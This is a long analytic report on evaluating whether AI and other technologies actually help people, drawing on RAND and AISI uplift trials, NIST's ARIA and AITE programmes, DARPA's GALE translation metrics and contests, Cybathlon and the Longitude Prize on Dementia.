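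The version of the product tested also matters. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety filters that normally screen requests, since a determined attacker might get round them. A buyer needs to test the version its employees will use, including its refusals. In the RAND trial, the model refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and Aguirre and colleagues found that this made them less efficient. Such refusals show that a safeguard is working in a test of misuse, but they are a defect for a company whose security staff ask the same questions for legitimate reasons.

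Recruiting participants should be easier for studies of useful AI help than for studies of criminal misuse. A hospital can enrol its own nurses, while misuse researchers can't enrol real criminals and have to use students or professionals, whose motives are different.

The institutes concentrate on risk mainly because governments asked them to. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI, the American institute, has been seeking experts for national security evaluations, red-teaming and guidance on secure deployment. It is also sensible for the institutes to test for risks while developers measure benefits. A developer can advertise evidence that its model helps customers, but it gains little by learning that the model helps attackers, since the harm would fall on other people. Buyers still lack a neutral comparison of how well different models would help them.

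A metric of how much AI helps cyber defenders would fit a security mandate as it stands. AISI says that advanced AI can strengthen defenders as well as attackers. The institute could recruit people who maintain computer networks in hospitals or town halls, give a random half of them an AI model, and count the weaknesses each group correctly repairs in a day. The result would matter for national security and would also help hospitals choose which assistant to buy.

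### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's original plans for its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme would have allowed it to measure uplift. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), which introduced the programme, several thousand people were to use AI applications under test or control conditions. The pilot in autumn 2024 was far smaller. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues published its results in November 2025 in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

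Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios. A television guide had to avoid spoilers, a meal planner had to respect dietary needs, and a travel planner had to stick to facts. NIST chose these harmless subjects to stand in for serious ones. For example, a chatbot that reveals spoilers might also reveal private data.

NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed set of prompts. The meal planner got eight, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.
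- In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. Any adult living in the United States could join, and Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 enrolled.
- In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes, such as planning a trip they might want to take.

Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations. The red teamers and field testers also completed questionnaires, which NIST (2025) reproduces in full. Field testers rated, among other things, how helpful and accurate the information seemed, whether they had found it quickly, and whether they trusted the application.

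*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combines these judgements into its Contextual Robustness Index. NIST converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Within each testing level, it averages the annotators' answers and the users' answers separately, then averages the two results. The overall index is the highest score from the three levels. In the field test of the television guide, for example, the annotators' score was 3.58 and the users' was 5.00. The average of the two, 4.29, was the guide's highest score at any level and therefore its index.

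| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Index | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score makes sense for risk, because good results elsewhere shouldn't hide a dangerous failure, but it works badly as a measure of help. The meal planner's index of 6.30 comes entirely from the level that involved no users and only a few prompts. Field testers were fairly happy with the planner, and their score was 2.03, but the index would have been the same if their score had been 6. A developer who wanted to lower the index would first work on the planner's responses to the fixed prompts.

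Users and annotators also noticed different things. Field testers of the television guide reported no spoilers, while the annotators' risk score for broken rules in the same test was 3.26. Part of the gap may come from the definition of a broken rule, which included withholding permitted information. But questionnaires are also a poor way to detect mistakes that users cannot see, since someone who has never seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, and someone planning a holiday may not know that a bus route is fictional.

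ARIA did not measure whether the applications helped anyone. It had no comparison group that planned trips with an ordinary search engine, and nobody checked whether the plans would have worked. NIST could have added both at modest cost. One of its fixed prompts asked how a trip from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor should change if a friend uses a wheelchair. Half of the field testers could have planned that trip with the application and half without it, and a reviewer could have checked whether the trains on each route ran and the stations had lifts.

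The pilot was too small to compare products. The published index examples drew on questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Greenberg and colleagues advise against ranking the models because the index does not yet include a measure of uncertainty.

NIST has since concentrated on helping others run tests of this kind. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released for comment in August, sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. In September NIST followed it with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. These documents could help a hospital run a better trial than it would have designed by itself, but they won't make its result comparable with that of another hospital, which will have chosen different goals and tasks.

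### Tests without users

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a standalone test that produces comparable scores. Organisations submit unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the models on the data, which the developers have never seen. This prevents a model from scoring well because its training data contained the answers. The three initial tasks all involve image analysis, one each in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026).

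AITE began with results from a single model. Under NIST's road map (2026), hundreds of tests would run fully automatically, and a public leaderboard would show each model's name, scores and margins of error. This design does not measure how users perform, but the organisations that supply the data could add a test that does. A genomics laboratory, for example, could ask its technicians to analyse the same hidden images, first alone and then with one of the leading models. NIST would already have measured the model alone, so the laboratory would have all three averages it needs to calculate uplift and synergy.

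AISI has its own automated measure, a time horizon for cybersecurity. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates the length of task that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost six times a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

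This test is also becoming too easy. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. AISI is developing harder tests.

The RAND trial appeared in the same month as these figures, but its participants used models no newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it can't show whether Mythos Preview would have helped them. An institute that wants to know what the latest model can do will naturally look at the automated test first.

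For some tasks, the automated test may be enough. If a system can finish a job alone, a novice who hands the job over will achieve about what the system does, so uplift will be at least A − H. An institute can estimate this lower bound without recruiting anyone to use the system. The estimate fails when people interfere with good answers, as the clerks in the opening example did, or when the task requires physical work, local knowledge or a person's consent.

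### What makes uplift trials difficult

*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., March 2026) reports on interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 people who run these trials. Most worked in the United States. Only one worked for an AI company, so the findings provide little evidence about what developers do internally.

The product can change during the trial. An interviewee who was designing a cybersecurity study had seen a model run code without difficulty. Later the model, under the same name, refused many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If such a change reaches all participants at once, the trial can still measure the effect of having a service that changed partway through, but if it reaches some earlier than others, the people in the AI group have not all used the same product. The interviewees want developers to guarantee a fixed version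 for the length of a study. This would make the result easier to interpret, though customers may have moved on to another version by the time the result is published.

Researchers must decide how much autocomplete software to take away from the unaided group, since programmers already had such software before Copilot. They must also keep the group from secretly using AI. As one interviewee remarked, people who don't get the drug in a drug trial usually can't obtain it elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that blocked AI tools, but 4 of the 76 people in their internet group still reported using some. Other teams offer an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to cheating and the researchers can exclude their data.

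Participants always know whether they have AI, and those who expect it to help may work differently as a result. Researchers can at least keep graders from knowing which participants had it, as Hong and colleagues did. Results also depend on participants' skill with AI, since a complete beginner may gain nothing today but a great deal after six months of practice. Specialists cost more than students, so one interviewee who wanted to study lawyers recruited law students instead.

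This work takes a lot of time and effort. The biology trial scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of its 153 participants, or almost 24,000 hours in total, to compare people with and without AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI companies start by tracking automation with standalone evaluations and staff surveys, because trials comparing humans and AI take significantly more effort. Each new model also requires recruiting a new group of people.

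The number of people depends on how small a difference the trial has to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The average uplift of 0.53 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for generative AI requires about 56 people in each group. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, so a typical one is just large enough to show that an average AI product is better than none. Two good products will differ by much less. If the gap between them is 0.13, a quarter of the average uplift, the trial needs about 930 people for each product.

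Short online tasks make even that affordable. Comparing five products would take about 4,650 people, without an unaided group. AISI does not report how long its tasks took, but if each person worked for half an hour, the total would be about 2,300 hours, a tenth of the time in the biology trial. AISI already has the tasks, rubrics and graders. Cost is a serious obstacle to trials in laboratories and hospitals, but a national institute could afford to repeat the comparison for ordinary office work whenever the leading models change.

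The interviewees suggested ways to lower the cost further. A shared library of tasks would save each team from inventing its own. Organisations could turn staged rollouts into trials, as the British government could have done with Copilot. AI agents could test a study for faulty instructions before people take part, but Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may not behave as people would. They also think public and charitable bodies are well placed to fund trials of several companies' models, since no single organisation has much incentive to do so.

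### What follows from a bad result

AISI did not name the model in its workplace pilot, so a poor result would not have hurt the developer. The institute's trends report also does not compare specific models or developers. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, and NIST published its example scores under the letters A, B and C. AITE comes closest to putting pressure on developers because it is the only one of these programmes that will name models on a public leaderboard, but it leaves out users. A developer who expects a low score can also decline to take part, and NIST states that naming a product does not imply endorsement.

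Results influence what governments do. AISI tracks cyber capabilities so that officials can prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses on protecting themselves. This puts the burden of responding on the businesses. The workplace pilot similarly aims to inform policy on jobs, not to change how anyone designs an assistant.

Anonymity helps an institute that depends on developers' cooperation. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and a developer might be less willing to grant pre-release access to a body that also published unflattering comparisons of its products. An assistive trial needs less cooperation, because the institute can buy a subscription like any other customer. The institute would still need the developer's help to keep the model from changing during the trial, and licence terms might forbid the test.

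Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models give attackers. A regulator with that power could ask for evidence of useful help in the same report. The regulator would have to set the tasks and the rules for recruiting participants. The standard uplift benchmarks that RAND calls for in cybersecurity would meet part of that need.

A purchasing agency could act without new regulation. CAISI is developing workflow tests with GSA. If those tests included employees, and agencies agreed beforehand to buy according to the results, a supplier with a poor assistive score would lose sales.

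## Research funding tied to human correction in DARPA's translation programme

A research funder can influence a technology earlier than a buyer can, because it pays before there is a product and can stop paying if the results disappoint. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used its funding this way in its Global Autonomous Language Exploitation programme (GALE), which began in 2005 and judged research teams by how much a person had to correct their software's translations. Unlike DARPA's prize contests, GALE paid the teams while they worked.

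The software had to turn Arabic and Chinese broadcasts, news reports and web pages into English and pick out what military staff needed to know. DARPA received 21 proposals, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Firms Continue GALE Work on Automated Translation (updated)*. It chose three teams, led by IBM, the nonprofit research institute SRI International and the research contractor BBN Technologies. Bergstein (2006) reported in *High tech federal agency trying to build a better translator* that each year DARPA could drop the worst team or shut down the whole programme.

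### Counting corrections

GALE's main score was the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER). An editor compares the machine's translation with a careful human translation of the same passage. The editor then changes the machine's version as little as possible until it has the same meaning in understandable English. A program counts the changes:

HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the human translation

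A shift moves a word or group of words to another place and counts as one edit, however long the group. Punctuation marks count as words. DARPA subtracted HTER from 100% and called the result accuracy.

In an invented example, the human translation is "The minister postponed her visit to Cairo until Monday." and the machine produces "The minister delayed until Monday the visit Cairo." The editor replaces the second "the" with "her" and inserts "to", but leaves "delayed" and the word order alone because neither changes the meaning. Dividing the two edits by the length of the human translation (nine words and a full stop) gives an HTER of 20%, or 80% accuracy. The automatic version, translation edit rate (TER), compares the machine's sentence directly with the human translation. It also counts the verb and the word order as edits, so the error rate is 40%.

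The standard HTER formula weights all edits equally, so a missing "not" counts no more than a missing "the". Olive (2006), DARPA's programme manager, also lists a weighted version in *Language Research at DARPA*.

The score also depends on the editors. In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) coached their editors to make few changes, because an editor in a hurry might paste in the human translation. For the official evaluation, three people edited each passage, two reviewers revised their work, and the lowest count for each sentence became the score. Roukos (2006), in *Rosetta*, reports that the error rate on IBM's Arabic news translations fell from 21.2% after the first round of editing to 16.5% in the final score, although the translations were the same. When IBM's own staff edited 18 of the articles, they found an error rate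 of 32.9%, while the official editors found 19.2%, so DARPA could not have compared the teams if each had graded itself.

### BLEU, the automatic surrogate

Before GALE, the usual measure of translation quality was BLEU, which IBM introduced in 2001. It calculates what fraction of the machine's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in one or more human translations. The score is the geometric mean of those four fractions, with a penalty for output that is too short.

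There is nothing wrong with the editor's corrected sentence above, "The minister delayed until Monday her visit to Cairo." Measured against the human translation, its four fractions are 9/10, 5/9, 2/8 and 1/7, which gives a BLEU score of 0.37 out of 1. More human translations help, since one may say "delayed", but no set of translations covers every good way to write a sentence.

Olive called BLEU a great research tool for systems of low to middling quality, but thought it insensitive to whether a translation was accurate or comprehensible. Przybocki, Sanders and Le, who prepared the GALE evaluation at NIST, wrote in *Edit Distance* (2006) that nobody had proved BLEU could show "how useful the translations might be to an end user".

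Snover and colleagues tested how well the scores agreed with human opinion. They took 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, and correlated each score with the average rating from two judges. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Score | Uses a human editor? | Correlation with judges |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, four human translations | No | 0.39 |
| TER, four human translations | No | 0.54 |
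| BLEU, one edited translation | Yes | 0.58 |
| HTER | Yes | 0.63 |

Using the edited translation as BLEU's reference closed most of the gap with HTER, so the editor's work mattered more than the choice of formula. The judges' ratings were not a very reliable standard, since their correlation with each other was only 0.48. In NIST's own trial on Chinese news, with ten editors, Przybocki and colleagues found a narrower gap, with correlations of 0.83 for edit distance and 0.76 for BLEU.

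BLEU takes almost no effort to run once the human translations exist. HTER took Snover's editors three to seven minutes a sentence, and NIST's volunteers edited between 530 and 830 words an hour. Roukos lists 10,000 words for each of four kinds of material. If that was the amount for each language, the three teams produced 240,000 words, and having three people each edit all of them took about 870 to 1,360 hours in total, before any review. That is roughly a twentieth of the time scheduled for the biology trial with novices. This much editing is practical for a funder once a year, but not for a developer testing every new version of a program.

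Snover and colleagues considered HTER unsuitable for day-to-day development and suggested using it periodically. The teams relied on automatic scores in between. *DARPA/IPTO Final Report Option I/Phase III* (Makhoul, 2010), for instance, reports the BBN team's progress on Arabic speech with a formula that combines TER and BLEU.

These surrogates were much less reliable for a single document than for a large collection. When Roukos used BLEU to predict the HTER of a news article, the typical error was more than five percentage points, about as large as the step from one year's Arabic target to the next. IBM estimated that it needed about 100 articles near the pass mark to reduce the error to half a point. GALE used automatic scores to guide development and people to check the result, which resembles the tiers that Kulveit and colleagues propose for AI. It also shows that a developer needs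 a lot of test material to predict from an automatic score whether it will pass.

### What happened when teams missed

Before GALE, DARPA put the accuracy of existing systems at 55% for text and 35% for speech. It wanted 95% for both within five years.

| Evaluation | Some of the targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 75% for text, 65% for speech | Teams largely passed |
| Second year | News text: 80% for Arabic and 75% for Chinese, on 90% of the material | Disappointing results in Chinese |
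| Third year | Speech: 85% on 85% of Arabic, 80% on 80% of Mandarin | BBN passed all four Arabic tests and one of four Chinese tests |

In the first year, BBN's team scored 75.3% on Arabic text and 75.2% on Chinese text, just above the 75% target. A margin that small means little, given how much the number of editing rounds could change a score. Its speech results, 69.4% for Arabic and 67.1% for Mandarin, exceeded the speech target by a wider margin. Bergstein reports that DARPA took three months to announce its decision and then kept all three teams.

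DARPA's first targets applied to average accuracy, so a team could offset some very bad translations with very good ones. From the second year, DARPA made the test harder: teams had to reach the required accuracy on most of the material. A funder measuring uplift could likewise require a tool to help most of its users, not just raise their average score.

Chinese remained a problem for the teams, which did worse against their Chinese targets than their Arabic ones even though the Chinese targets were lower. Language Log's *HTER* (2008) describes a panel at a GALE meeting on what to do about Chinese-English translation, with a censored expletive in its title.

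Teams that struggled could be evaluated again. *Development of SRI's translation systems for broadcast news and broadcast conversations* (Zheng, Wang and Ayan, 2008) describes new systems that SRI built for a "retest evaluation" in January 2008. BBN's team also improved its Chinese speech recognition for a retest. *AGILE's Progress in Speech to Text* (Nguyen, Lamel and Woodland, 2008) reports 13% fewer transcription errors in December 2007 than in June, on an hour of speech that the team had not used for tuning. The retest gave the team a reason to work on Chinese, but the team also had more training data by then, so the retest alone cannot explain the improvement.

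DARPA may have used the timing of its payments as a milder penalty. Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN* reports that BBN got $13 million for Arabic in January of the third year and another $5 million for Mandarin only later. The article does not say that the Mandarin results caused the delay.

After BBN missed three of its four Chinese targets that year, it analysed its errors and planned a special effort on Chinese for the next phase. Its Chinese results were still the best of any team's, and BBN found that human translators were also less accurate in Chinese than in Arabic. UPI (2009) reported that DARPA gave BBN another $14 million in July 2009 to continue its Arabic work.

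The threat of removal was not necessarily empty. Before the first evaluation, John Makhoul, who led BBN's team, called being ejected "unthinkable", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*. But DARPA had hired three of the strongest groups in a small field, and dropping one would have removed a third of the competition. A funder in that position can more credibly threaten to delay or reduce a payment than to expel a team.

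The outcome of the 95% target is harder to trace. In its 2010 *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, part of its budget request, DARPA still planned to reach the target in the 2011 financial year. The next year's edition no longer gives the figure and does not report the accuracy the teams had achieved. In the programme's final year, BBN was hoping for 90%, according to Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing*.

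### How far HTER is an assistive metric

In HTER, the editor only has to make the machine's translation agree with a human translation that already gives the right answer, and does not use the translation for anything. A working translator has the Arabic original and a draft of unknown quality, and must find the errors before correcting them.

HTER also counts the fewest possible edits rather than the time a translator needs. A draft with two obvious mistakes may be quicker to fix than one with a single mistake that reads naturally. Finally, nobody in the evaluation translates without the machine, so there is no baseline for calculating uplift. A draft that saved a translator hours could have the same HTER as one that saved no time.

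HTER is best described as a standalone test that people score. It is a better proxy for usefulness than BLEU because a human editor at least judges whether the meaning is right.

DARPA had tests that came closer to measuring assistance, because they scored what a reader understood with the system's help. In one, which Olive describes, 38 people read machine translations of Arabic news and editorials and answered questions about them. A 1992 DARPA translation evaluation had also included a comprehension test (White, O'Connell and Carlson 1993, *Evaluation of Machine Translation*). Olive noted that readers can infer what a faulty translation meant, and considered edit distance the better measure of quality once accuracy reached 90 to 95%. That is a good reason to use HTER to find the remaining errors, but an assistive metric should also measure a reader's ability to work out the meaning.

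IBM's slides also mention a "utility" evaluation, which would compare what people produced with a GALE system and with a baseline system. This is close to an uplift trial, except that the comparison is with an older tool rather than no tool. But the slides describe its rules as open and its purpose as showcasing the technology. DARPA instead based its pass-or-fail funding decisions on HTER and a question-answering contest, neither of which tested the software with users. The contest was an autonomy benchmark in which the software had to reach a set percentage of human performance at answering questions about a large collection of documents.

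These tests missed that software could help people decide what to read even when it got nearly half the words wrong by DARPA's measure. US Central Command received about 5,000 Arabic articles a week, and after software had translated and filtered them, analysts sent only about 300 to human translators. In *Soldiers Search Syntax*, Robinson credits this to GALE, but Olive's slides give the same two figures for May 2005, six months before DARPA awarded the first GALE contracts. Olive rates the technology available then at 55% accuracy for text and calls it "triage quality".

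The office grew after it adopted the software. Before May 2004 it had two people, who worked only with English sources. By March 2006 it had 19, including four linguists, and handled 1,500 requests for information a year. The software was probably only one reason for this growth, and the slides don't compare the office with one that didn't have the software. An evaluator could have measured assistance there directly by counting how many important articles an analyst found in an hour with each version of the system.

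DARPA's stated aims also shifted. In its 2010 budget request, the agency said GALE would "eliminate the need for translation and subject matter experts". A year later, it gave the purpose as "reducing the cost and effort of translation and analysis". HTER would have suited either aim, because a falling error rate brings a system closer to both helping translators and replacing them.

### Search engines and explainable AI

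NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992 with DARPA's support, reduces the human work of evaluation by reusing people's judgments. Participants run their search engines on the same documents and queries. People then judge whether the top results are relevant, and researchers can use those judgments to score later systems automatically. People therefore do most of the work once, whereas HTER needs a new round of editing whenever the translation changes.

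A 2010 economic study by RTI International for NIST estimated that TREC was responsible for about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, and that each dollar spent on it returned between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. The one-third figure is an informed guess, because the study had no comparison case without TREC and relied partly on a survey of search researchers. TREC's judges assess documents, and nobody measures whether people find what they are searching for sooner, so it is not an assistive test.

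DARPA came nearer to that with its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. It funded systems that could explain their decisions and required the teams to test those explanations on users. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, according to a retrospective by the programme's managers. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of understanding an explanation could make performance worse. A funder that had asked users only which system they preferred would have overestimated the benefit of explanations. However, the teams worked on different tasks with different systems, so their results could not be used to produce a ranking like GALE's.

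### Reaching companies that pay for their own research

GALE funding mattered far more to BBN than to IBM. IBM's first agreement was worth $12.9 million, which would have been about 0.2% of its $6 billion annual research budget even if spent in a single year. The Spokesman-Review describes BBN as a $200 million company, and the $18 million it received for the third year was about 9% of that figure. A grant condition is therefore a strong lever on research contractors and university laboratories but a weak one on a large technology company.

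The difference is probably greater for AI today. DARPA spent $46.4 million on GALE in the 2009 financial year, spread over several teams. By June 2025, OpenAI's annual revenue was more than 200 times that amount. The US government spends close to $3 billion a year on AI research, which could fund many programmes of GALE's size, but no leading developer needs one of those grants to survive.

IBM nevertheless accepted an annual public test and the risk of losing to its rivals. It may have wanted the training data, the university partners or the military as a customer. TREC attracts companies without paying for their research, because it gives them test collections that would be expensive to build alone. A funder trying to reach AI developers could likewise pay for something they lack, such as a standing group of nurses or programmers who try each new model on fresh tasks. It could offer this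 service free to any company that let it publish the results.

A funder could copy GALE's yearly test for the researchers it supports, but change what the test measures. Teams would develop their tools using whatever automatic score they liked. Once a year, an independent evaluator would run an uplift trial of the tools, and the next payment would depend on the result. The funder should set aside money for the evaluator from the start, since a team that pays for the trial out of its own grant has a reason to keep it small.

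## Prize rules that exclude the human and prize rules that require one

Acemoglu and colleagues want prizes for pro-worker AI modelled on DARPA's contests. But DARPA barred people from participating in the scored part of its Grand Challenges for driverless vehicles and its recent AI Cyber Challenge. Copying those rules would produce another autonomy benchmark. Cybathlon and the Longitude Prize on Dementia instead required entrants to build for a person with a disability and show that the person could use the result.

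### Vehicles without drivers

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the desert from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. DARPA's *Rules* offered no second prize and promised no government contract. Once a vehicle was moving, it had to navigate without a driver or remote control. The best vehicle traveled 7.5 miles before it got stuck on a rock, according to R&D World, and DARPA did not award the prize.

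| Contest | Finalists | Finished | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, desert | 15 | 0 | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005, desert | 23 | 4 within the ten-hour limit | $2 million, Stanford University |
| 2007, staged city | 11 | 6 | $2 million, team led by Carnegie Mellon University |

In 2005, Stanford's winning car drove 131 miles (Route Fifty, *Stanford grabs DARPA Grand Challenge purse*, 2005) in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of 19 miles an hour. In 2007, the vehicles had to deal with moving traffic, and DARPA scored them on time and on how well they followed California's driving rules.

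Many of the people involved went on to build the self-driving industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009, which later became Waymo. Chris Urmson, technical director of the Carnegie Mellon team, ran Google's project for several years and then co-founded the self-driving truck company Aurora. David Hall entered his own vehicle in the first contest, and his audio company, Velodyne, then developed a spinning laser sensor. Most of the 2007 finishers carried the sensor, and early self-driving cars used it widely.

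DARPA (2014) concedes that the contests' effect is hard to quantify. Carnegie Mellon had been building self-driving vehicles since the 1980s, partly with DARPA's money, so the contests did not create the field. They probably contributed more by gathering scattered researchers around one test and showing investors that the problem was solvable.

The ban on drivers suited an agency that wanted to keep soldiers out of dangerous vehicles. It also meant that a device that warned a tired driver of a sharp bend would have scored nothing, even if it might have saved many lives.

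### Software repair without programmers

The AI Cyber Challenge ran for two years and ended in August 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much other software depends. The rules prohibited human interaction. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, the scoring rewarded systems for finding flaws, proving they were real and repairing them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy.

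Seven teams each won $2 million in the semifinal and went on to compete for another $8.5 million (DARPA, 2024). Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung Research, won the first prize of $4 million. Together the finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found previously unknown flaws, and CyberScoop reports that they automatically repaired 11 of these in Java software but none in C software.

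All seven finalists agreed to publish their tools for anyone to use, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A published tool can still go unused, and the organisers set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that could show their technology in use in critical infrastructure. This approach is useful for any prize because it pays for adoption separately from the contest score.

These tools will mostly assist people, even though the competition's rules excluded them. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and someone has to decide whether to accept each repair. A tool that explains its repair in two clear sentences may save that person an hour, but the explanation would not have earned its makers any points. DARPA could have tested whether tools helped maintainers by giving them repairs from different finalists, some subtly wrong, and measuring how long they took to accept the good repairs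 and reject the bad ones.

### Racing with a device

Robert Riener of the Swiss university ETH Zurich founded Cybathlon in 2013 because developers of assistive technology often failed to consult the people who would use it. The competitors, called pilots, are people with disabilities who race each other using devices such as powered wheelchairs, artificial arms and exoskeletons. In the arm race, they had eight minutes for six tasks based on chores such as making breakfast and doing laundry. The team that completes the most tasks wins, with time as the tiebreaker.

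*How the CYBATHLON Competition Has Advanced Assistive Technologies* (Jaeger, de Souza Baptista and colleagues, 2023) shows how closely teams designed for the course. The 2016 wheelchair race included a staircase of three steps, and one team's mechanism could climb only three. The organisers lengthened the staircase to six steps for 2020, and every wheelchair that entered could climb a staircase of any length.

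Simple devices often beat advanced ones. A hook that the pilot operated with a cable and shoulder movements won the arm race in 2016, and another body-powered gripper won in 2020. These wins may show that reliability matters more than sophistication. But Jaeger and colleagues, several of whom organise or compete in Cybathlon, note that the races last only four to ten minutes and that simple devices make users compensate with tiring body movements. A winning hook may therefore be the worse choice for all-day use.

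Cybathlon scores the pilot and the device together. It does not measure what the same pilot could do without the device or with a rival's, so a result cannot separate a good arm from a good pilot. Pilots' skill clearly matters. The same pilot won the wheelchair race in both 2016 and 2020, and in the 2020 survey by Meyer, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on the influence of CYBATHLON on the development and acceptance*, pilots who used their device in daily life tended to rank higher. There were few of them:

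| Race | Pilots surveyed | Used the device in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial arm | 9 | 5 |
| Bicycle with electrical muscle stimulation | 8 | 3 |
| Artificial leg | 5 | 1 |
| Exoskeleton | 8 | 0 |
| Powered wheelchair | 5 | 0 |

The pilots rated their satisfaction with their devices at 3.98 out of 5 on average, and 30 of the 35 had helped to develop them. Most of those who did not use their devices at home cited availability, cost or similar obstacles. Many of the devices were prototypes that existed only for research or the race. Meyer and colleagues expect that most will never go on sale, because sponsors pay for a team to compete and the money seldom lasts until there is a product. A few companies that took part sell devices, including the wheelchair makers Scewo and Caterwil, though these companies might have existed without Cybathlon.

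Involving real users makes such a contest slow and demanding. Organisers publish the rule book years ahead, and every pilot needs a medical check. Most pilots appear to be unpaid volunteers, and some trained for more than 20 hours a week before the 2020 event. Cybathlon drew a record 67 teams in 2024, but its organisers have since announced that the project at ETH Zurich is over. Another organisation may hold the next edition in Asia in 2028. A four-year cycle is tolerable for wheelchairs, but the rules of an AI contest on that schedule would be several generations of technology out of date by the time it named a winner.

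### The Longitude Prize on Dementia

This British prize for technology to help people with dementia live independently for longer opened in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Its organisers specified the problem and left the solution to the entrants, so the rules still applied after AI's capabilities had changed completely. The organisers selected 24 teams from 163 eligible applications and gave each £80,000. Five finalists received another £300,000 each, and the winner received £1 million.

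The Longitude Prize on Dementia's *Innovator Handbook* (2024) required that people with dementia be the primary users of each product and that entrants design it with them. Judges assessed whether a product supported independence, adapted to its user, worked reliably and had a credible route to market. Researchers at the London School of Economics evaluated the five finalists independently and gave the judges their findings.

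The finalists' products did such different jobs that no common test could have ranked them. They included a watch that predicts falls, a telephone that displays reminders, and a sensor box that shows relatives whether someone is up and the heating is on. With the sensor box, the person the prize was meant to help can be almost entirely passive. That may be what some families need, but a rule about primary users did not guarantee that those users would do much.

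On 18 March 2026 the prize went to CrossSense, an AI assistant in smart glasses that labels objects and talks the wearer through tasks such as making tea. Harris (2026), in *University of Sussex scientist part of the winning team*, reports that 250 people with experience of dementia helped design it. The makers plan to release it in early 2027, so the prize can't yet be judged by sales.

There is some evidence of uplift. The University of Sussex tested the glasses with 23 pairs of people with dementia and their carers, according to Big Issue. Participants with dementia correctly named 46% of household items without the glasses and 82% with them. An hour after taking the glasses off, they still named 78% correctly.

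The first increase is expected, since the glasses label objects. The result without them is more interesting because it suggests that people had relearned the words. But Join Dementia Research describes a single home visit of up to two hours in which the same people did tasks with and without the glasses, so some of the gain might come from practice or from hearing the right answers a little earlier. A second group that spent the hour going through the same objects with a carer would have shown how much the glasses contributed.

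The whole programme cost £7.73 million, according to Innovate UK's *Process evaluation of the Longitude Prize on Dementia Discovery Awards* (2024). Of this, £4.42 million went to entrants as awards, and £3.31 million, or 43%, went to running the prize and supporting the teams. Even so, several teams struggled to find people with dementia to test their products, and teams outside Britain and North America got less help with this.

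The London evaluators, De Poli, Knapp and colleagues (2026), caution in *Innovation by Design* that even a carefully designed product can fail if users and carers lack confidence with it, and that care providers have their own difficulties buying and installing new technology. DARPA's bonus for deployment would have suited this prize well. The organisers could have held back part of the £1 million until, say, 500 people were still using the glasses after six months.

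### When the human stops adding anything

Chess shows that a contest requiring a person can continue after the person stops being useful. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to people, chess programs and any combination of the two. Grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using several programs on three ordinary machines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), the former world champion Garry Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer alone, which is positive synergy.

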